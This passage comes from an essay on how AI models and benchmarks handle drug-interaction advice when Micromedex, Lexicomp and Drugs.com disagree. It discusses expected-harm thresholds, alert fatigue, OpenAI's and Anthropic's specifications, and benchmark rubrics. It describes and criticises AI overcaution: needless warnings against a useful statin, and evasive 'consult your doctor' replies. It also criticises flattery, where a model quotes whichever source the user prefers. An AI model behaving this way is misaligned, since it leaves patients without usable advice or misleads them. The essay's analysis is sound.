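"Warn" covers very different advice, though. Telling the man to watch for bleeding burdens him very little, while telling him to avoid the combination could lead him to give up a useful statin. The harm values below are invented, but they show why the two warnings need different thresholds.

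| Advice | Cost if dangerous | Cost if harmless | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| Take both and watch for bleeding | 25 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Avoid the combination | 0 | 15 | 14.3 | 13.1 |

With these values, watching for bleeding is the best advice for any probability between about 1% and 36%. At 13%, advising against the combination is no better than saying nothing. Most disputed pairs probably fall in a similar range, where an easy precaution is worthwhile but a burdensome one isn't. This is a reason to doubt the most cautious rule, which goes straight to the burdensome precaution.

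The 0.13 is the chance that an interaction exists at all, and it is easy to confuse with the chance that a particular patient comes to harm when filling in the formula. For apixaban with an NSAID, the interaction is hardly in doubt, and the useful number is the one additional bleed for every 36 patients treated for a year in the Danish study. At that rate, a warning is worth giving if a bleed is more than 35 times as bad as a needless change of painkiller, and most people would agree that it is. For a single week of treatment, assuming a constant risk, the figure is about one additional bleed in 1,900 patients, and the case for a strong warning depends much more on whether another painkiller would work as well. The length of treatment can therefore matter more than which reference is right about severity.

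### Who may set the 20

The 20 is a judgment about how bad a bleed is compared with a lost or delayed treatment. It can't be looked up in a drug reference, and people reasonably differ about it. A patient who has already had a stroke may fear losing protection from clots more than a nosebleed, while someone who has needed a transfusion for a bleeding ulcer may fear another bleed more.

For advice about a patient's own treatment, the patient should make the final decision. A model can't sensibly ask the patient to quantify how much worse one kind of error is than the other, but it can explain what harm the warning is meant to prevent and what the drawbacks of the precaution are, so that the patient and doctor can weigh them. For alerts, the hospital should decide, because every needless alert takes attention away from other patients and the hospital can see how its staff respond.

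A developer has to choose a default and probably has an incentive to set it too high, because people may blame a chatbot for a bleed it failed to mention but are unlikely to trace a heart attack to a chatbot's advice against taking a statin. The developer should at least publish the default.

Benchmark makers can often avoid choosing an exact ratio of harms by working out where the advice would change. At a probability of 13%, warning is the better choice whenever a miss is more than about seven times as harmful as a needless warning, so a hospital that prefers a ratio of 10 and one that prefers 50 would both warn. At 5%, the advice changes at a ratio of 19, so a benchmark that used 20 would mark models wrong for using a slightly lower ratio, a difference in values too small to defend.

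### A patient, a pharmacist and an alert

The same rule can work well for one user and badly for another.

| Rule | Patient | Pharmacist | Automatic alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named source | Depends entirely on the source | Good if the pharmacist asked about that source | Consistent and easy to audit |
| Most cautious rating | Risks a needless refusal of treatment | Gives no grounds for calling the doctor | Far too many alerts |
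| Majority | Clear, but hides the dissent | Conflicts unexplained with an alert from the dissenting source | Workable, where most sources list the pair |
| Report the disagreement | Leaves the decision unmade | Useful, especially with the evidence | Would fire for nearly every pair |
| Expected harm | Best, if it ends in a clear action | Best, if it shows its assumptions | Best, if the hospital sets the threshold |

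A pharmacist needs more detail than the man with the new prescription. A good reply would give all three ratings, summarize the volunteer trial and the English cohort study, and conclude that the interaction alone is no reason to change the prescription. It could then suggest checking kidney function and looking for drugs known to strongly block P-glycoprotein. These details would let the pharmacist weigh the studies differently.

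An automatic alert has no room for such an explanation. The software either interrupts the prescriber or doesn't, so a rule that produces careful sentences is useless if it can't also produce that decision. The prescriptions from the United Arab Emirates show how much depends on the rule. Patients were taking about nine drugs each on average. An alert for every interaction rated major would fire this often:

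| Source of the rating | Major interactions in 130 prescriptions | Alerts per prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicomp | 64 | 0.5 |
| Drugs.com | 114 | 0.9 |
| Micromedex | 343 | 2.6 |

Under the most cautious rule, the rate would be higher than Micromedex's 2.6. Alerting whenever the references disagree would be worse still, because only 39 of the 1,143 interacting pairs had the same severity rating in all three references. The software would show an alert for the other 97%.

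Shareef and colleagues recommend tiered alerts, in which only severe interactions interrupt the prescriber and milder ones appear less intrusively. They also suggest accounting for the patient's age, kidney and liver problems, other illnesses and relevant genes. Tiers would suit disputed pairs well, because a note in the margin disrupts the prescriber much less than an interruption, so the threshold for showing one is lower. The hospital would still have to decide whose severity rating determines the tier.

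### What caution costs

Citing earlier work, Shareef and colleagues report that clinicians typically ignore 90% to 95% of interaction alerts, which fits the override rate that Merative cites. An override isn't always a mistake or a sign of inattention, since a doctor may have read the alert and decided to monitor the patient. But if most warnings change nothing, the formula above overstates their value.

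Suppose clinicians act on only a share *r* of warnings, and a needless alert costs the same interruption whether or not they override it. The threshold becomes:

p > L<sub>false</sub> / (L<sub>false</sub> + r × L<sub>miss</sub>)

With a ratio of 20, the threshold rises from 5% when clinicians act on every alert to 33% when they act on one in ten, and to 50% when they act on one in twenty. A hospital where doctors override 95% of alerts should therefore show only those that are more likely right than wrong. The share of alerts doctors act on, *r*, would vary, because they presumably take some alerts more seriously than others, and it might rise again if there were fewer alerts. The models in PsiBench that raised an alert for almost every order would lower it.

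Making warnings harder to ignore can delay treatment that patients need. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a randomized trial of an alert that all but blocked doctors from ordering warfarin together with the antibiotic Bactrim. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the comparison group. But the alert also delayed needed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and the trial ended early. Combining warfarin and Bactrim is risky, but for a pair such as dabigatran with atorvastatin, the same kind of barrier would cause such delays with little or no benefit.

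Patients who heed a warning may stop a drug they need. The US label for dabigatran carries a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, that stopping it early raises the risk of blood clots. For statins, Nielsen and Nordestgaard (2016) followed about 675,000 Danish users in *Negative statin-related news stories decrease statin persistence*. People were slightly more likely to stop early after negative news coverage, and those who stopped early had 26% more heart attacks and 18% more deaths from cardiovascular disease than those who continued. People who stop a drug differ from people who keep taking it, so stopping may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a chatbot that tells statin users to avoid their prescription gives them much the same message as the news stories, but addresses them personally.

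Cautious advice can cause harm even when the references agree. Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com all rate the interaction between rivaroxaban and carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, as major and advise avoiding the combination. But a patient who already takes both shouldn't stop one on their own, because stopping carbamazepine suddenly can bring on seizures and stopping rivaroxaban can lead to a clot. The model should tell the patient to keep taking both for now and call the prescriber the same day.

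### What developers' specifications say

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a description of how they want their models to behave. Both descriptions contain principles that rule out some of the five replies, though neither is a guide to drug interactions.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revised spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

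By that standard, the most cautious reply and the majority reply are both not fully honest, because each presents a disputed rating as settled. Reporting only the disagreement is honest but does little to help the man act.

The Spec also tells the model to approach questions objectively by default. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model can take a side when asked but shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Disputed drug pairs make such flattery unusually easy because a genuine reference supports either answer. If the man mentions that he has never liked the idea of statins, a model could please him by quoting Micromedex without saying anything false.

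The new Spec is also relevant to who sets the 20. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. The model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. A model that applies a hidden cost ratio and then flatly says "do not take them together" comes close to doing that. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A drug pair on which the references conflict would be a good one to add.

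An earlier version of the Spec gave more detail on contested evidence. OpenAI (2025) told the model to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. Where there are several perspectives, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. It also shouldn't feign neutrality when there is no valid opposing view, or withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Mowshowitz considers the old and new Specs similar in philosophy and practice, so these principles are still a reasonable guide to what OpenAI wants.

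For dabigatran with atorvastatin, acceptance and evidence happen to favor the same answer. They could conflict for another pair of drugs if two references repeated an old warning and a third included a new trial. The instruction to weigh both doesn't specify which should take priority. A reply based on expected harm would follow the trial, since acceptance matters to the patient only as a sign of what is true.

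Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says it directly shapes the model's behavior through training. *Claude's Constitution* says it is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, although it covers only the general-access models and not some built for specialized uses. It says Claude should be calibrated and open about its own confidence, and should generally avoid being deliberately vague. It also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. This guidance supports saying plainly that the evidence favors "minor" instead of describing two equal camps.

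Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described, so a published principle is weak evidence of what a model will tell a patient. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Spec. Outside benchmarks can check the same behavior without assuming the developer's interpretation is correct.

### Benchmarks that grade the reply

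*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the problem of conflicting references. It contains 920 items, each with a health question, a factual answer based on scientific evidence and two documents that contradict each other. One question is whether coffee can help people lose weight. The items cover only 81 different questions, but no document appears twice.

The models had to answer yes or no. These are the results for GPT-4o, which is far behind current models:

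| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 77.5% |
| The correct document | 97.5% |
| The incorrect document | 64.5% |
| Both, with the correct one first | 94.5% |
| Both, with the incorrect one first | 81.1% |

The order of the documents alone changed accuracy by 13 points, or about 120 items. Always answering "no" would have scored 73.5%, so the lower of the two scores isn't very impressive. But Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, scored just under 80% in either order.

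An assistant that looks up Micromedex and then Lexicomp could therefore give different advice from one that looks them up in the reverse order. Newer models may not have this problem, but a benchmark can easily test for it by supplying the entries in both orders and giving credit only if the advice stays the same.

*HealthContradict* can't show whether a model handles disagreement well in conversation, because the model must answer yes or no and can't mention the disagreement. It also uses questions whose answers the researchers considered known. A model that always picked the better-supported document would score perfectly, but that score wouldn't show what the model does when the evidence is too weak to favor either document.

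*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for models that search the web before answering. It sorts the search results for each question by type of conflict and defines an expected response to each type. The drug examples in the last column are not from the paper.

| Type of conflict | Expected response | Example from drug references |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer directly | Rivaroxaban with carbamazepine, which all three references advise against |
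| Complementary information | Combine the partial answers | Itraconazole with a proton pump inhibitor, where the capsule interacts and the solution doesn't |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Present the debate neutrally | Apixaban with diclofenac tablets, moderate or major |
| Outdated information | Follow the newer source | Paroxetine with tramadol in the 2019 and 2020 editions of the *Thesaurus* |
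| Misinformation | Disregard the false source | A warning that rests only on a retracted study |

They found that models often failed to respond as expected, and that prompting them to reason about the conflict first helped. The approach suits drug references because it separates disagreements into different kinds of problem with different solutions. But what counts as a good reply then depends on how someone classifies each conflict. If a test-writer classifies the disagreement over taking dabigatran with atorvastatin as conflicting opinions, a neutral account of both sides gets full marks, and a model that weighs the trial and the patient studies could lose points for taking a side. For medical advice, a neutral account is also incomplete, because the patient still needs to know what to do.

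HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades free-text replies to 5,000 health conversations. A panel of 262 physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model checks each reply against them. One theme is responding under uncertainty, where a good reply asks the user for more information if that could reduce the uncertainty, and hedges appropriately if it could not. By these criteria, a model should ask for a missing dose of diclofenac but hedge about taking dabigatran with simvastatin, because the studies conflict.

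### A rubric for disputed pairs

A rubric for drug interactions could combine these ideas in four criteria. The reply should name the conflict, give a usable action, ask for a patient fact that could change the advice, and not invent a consensus. The five replies to the man with the new prescription would do as follows:

| Reply | Names the conflict | Gives a usable action | Asks for a deciding fact | Invents no consensus |
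|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named source | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most cautious rating | No | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | No | No |
| Report the disagreement | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Expected harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most cautious reply fails on action because it doesn't tell the man which drug to leave out. The expected-harm reply meets all four criteria, partly because it was written to be complete. The decision rule requires only the action, so the same calculation could also lead to a terse "yes, take both." Naming the conflict is still useful because the man may later see Micromedex's warning, and he is less likely to panic and stop a drug if the model has already explained it.

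These criteria also need a check on whether the advice is good. The reply that follows Micromedex gives a usable action, but it delays a statin on weak evidence. The benchmark should first check whether the action is in a set of acceptable ones, and give no credit for style if it isn't. Otherwise a reply could describe the conflict perfectly, ask about kidney disease, recommend stopping dabigatran, and still get most of the points.

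The benchmark also needs drug pairs on which the references agree. Without them, a model could earn points by always claiming a disagreement. The references agree on rivaroxaban with carbamazepine, so a reply that says they disagree should lose as many points as one that claims agreement on a disputed pair. The grader should check any ratings the model quotes against the actual entries, because a made-up Lexicomp rating sounds as convincing as a real one.

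A model should get credit for asking for a fact about the patient only if that fact matters to the advice. For example, kidney disease matters for dabigatran because the kidneys remove most of the drug from the body. A routine list of ten questions would also mention kidneys, but it would make the useful question harder to notice and require the patient to answer more questions before getting any advice. The best replies give provisional advice first, then state how the missing fact would change it.

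### When reporting a disagreement becomes evasion

Rewarding models for reporting disagreement could teach them to avoid answering, because "Sources differ, so please consult your doctor" is nearly always true and rarely gets a developer into trouble. A model that learned to respond this way would seem humble but would be useless to someone who can't reach a doctor until Monday.

Models already tend to refer users elsewhere when challenged on medical questions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models responded when a simulated user challenged their answers. The models referred the user to an outside expert or source in 57% of health-advice replies, compared with 6% of replies to factual questions across all subjects. They kept their original claim in 65% of all replies, so a model can refer the user elsewhere without changing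 its answer.

That 57% doesn't measure evasion directly. It comes from only ten health-advice questions, repeated with different challenges, some of which invite a referral, such as the claim that the model isn't qualified to advise. The users were also disputing the model's answer, not pointing to a conflict the model had found between references. And sending someone to a doctor is often right, since a patient can't change a prescription alone. Still, the result shows that models readily make referrals when giving health advice, so a rubric that rewarded referral would encourage what they already do.

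Replies should still mention disagreement, because leaving it out would bring back the false certainty of the majority and most cautious replies. But reporting a conflict should count for little unless the reply also gives an action. A referral should count as an action only if it tells the patient whom to contact, how soon, and what to do with the tablets in the meantime. An example is "Ask your pharmacist before the weekend, and keep taking dabigatran until then," rather than "consult a professional."

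Benchmark makers can also detect evasion by changing the patient and comparing the replies. One version of the question could come from a man with healthy kidneys who takes no other medicines, and another from a man with severe kidney disease who takes ibuprofen every day for his back. The three references disagree about dabigatran with atorvastatin in both versions, but the second man needs urgent advice about the ibuprofen and whether his dabigatran dose is safe. A model that tells both men only that the references disagree has missed the second man's more dangerous problem.
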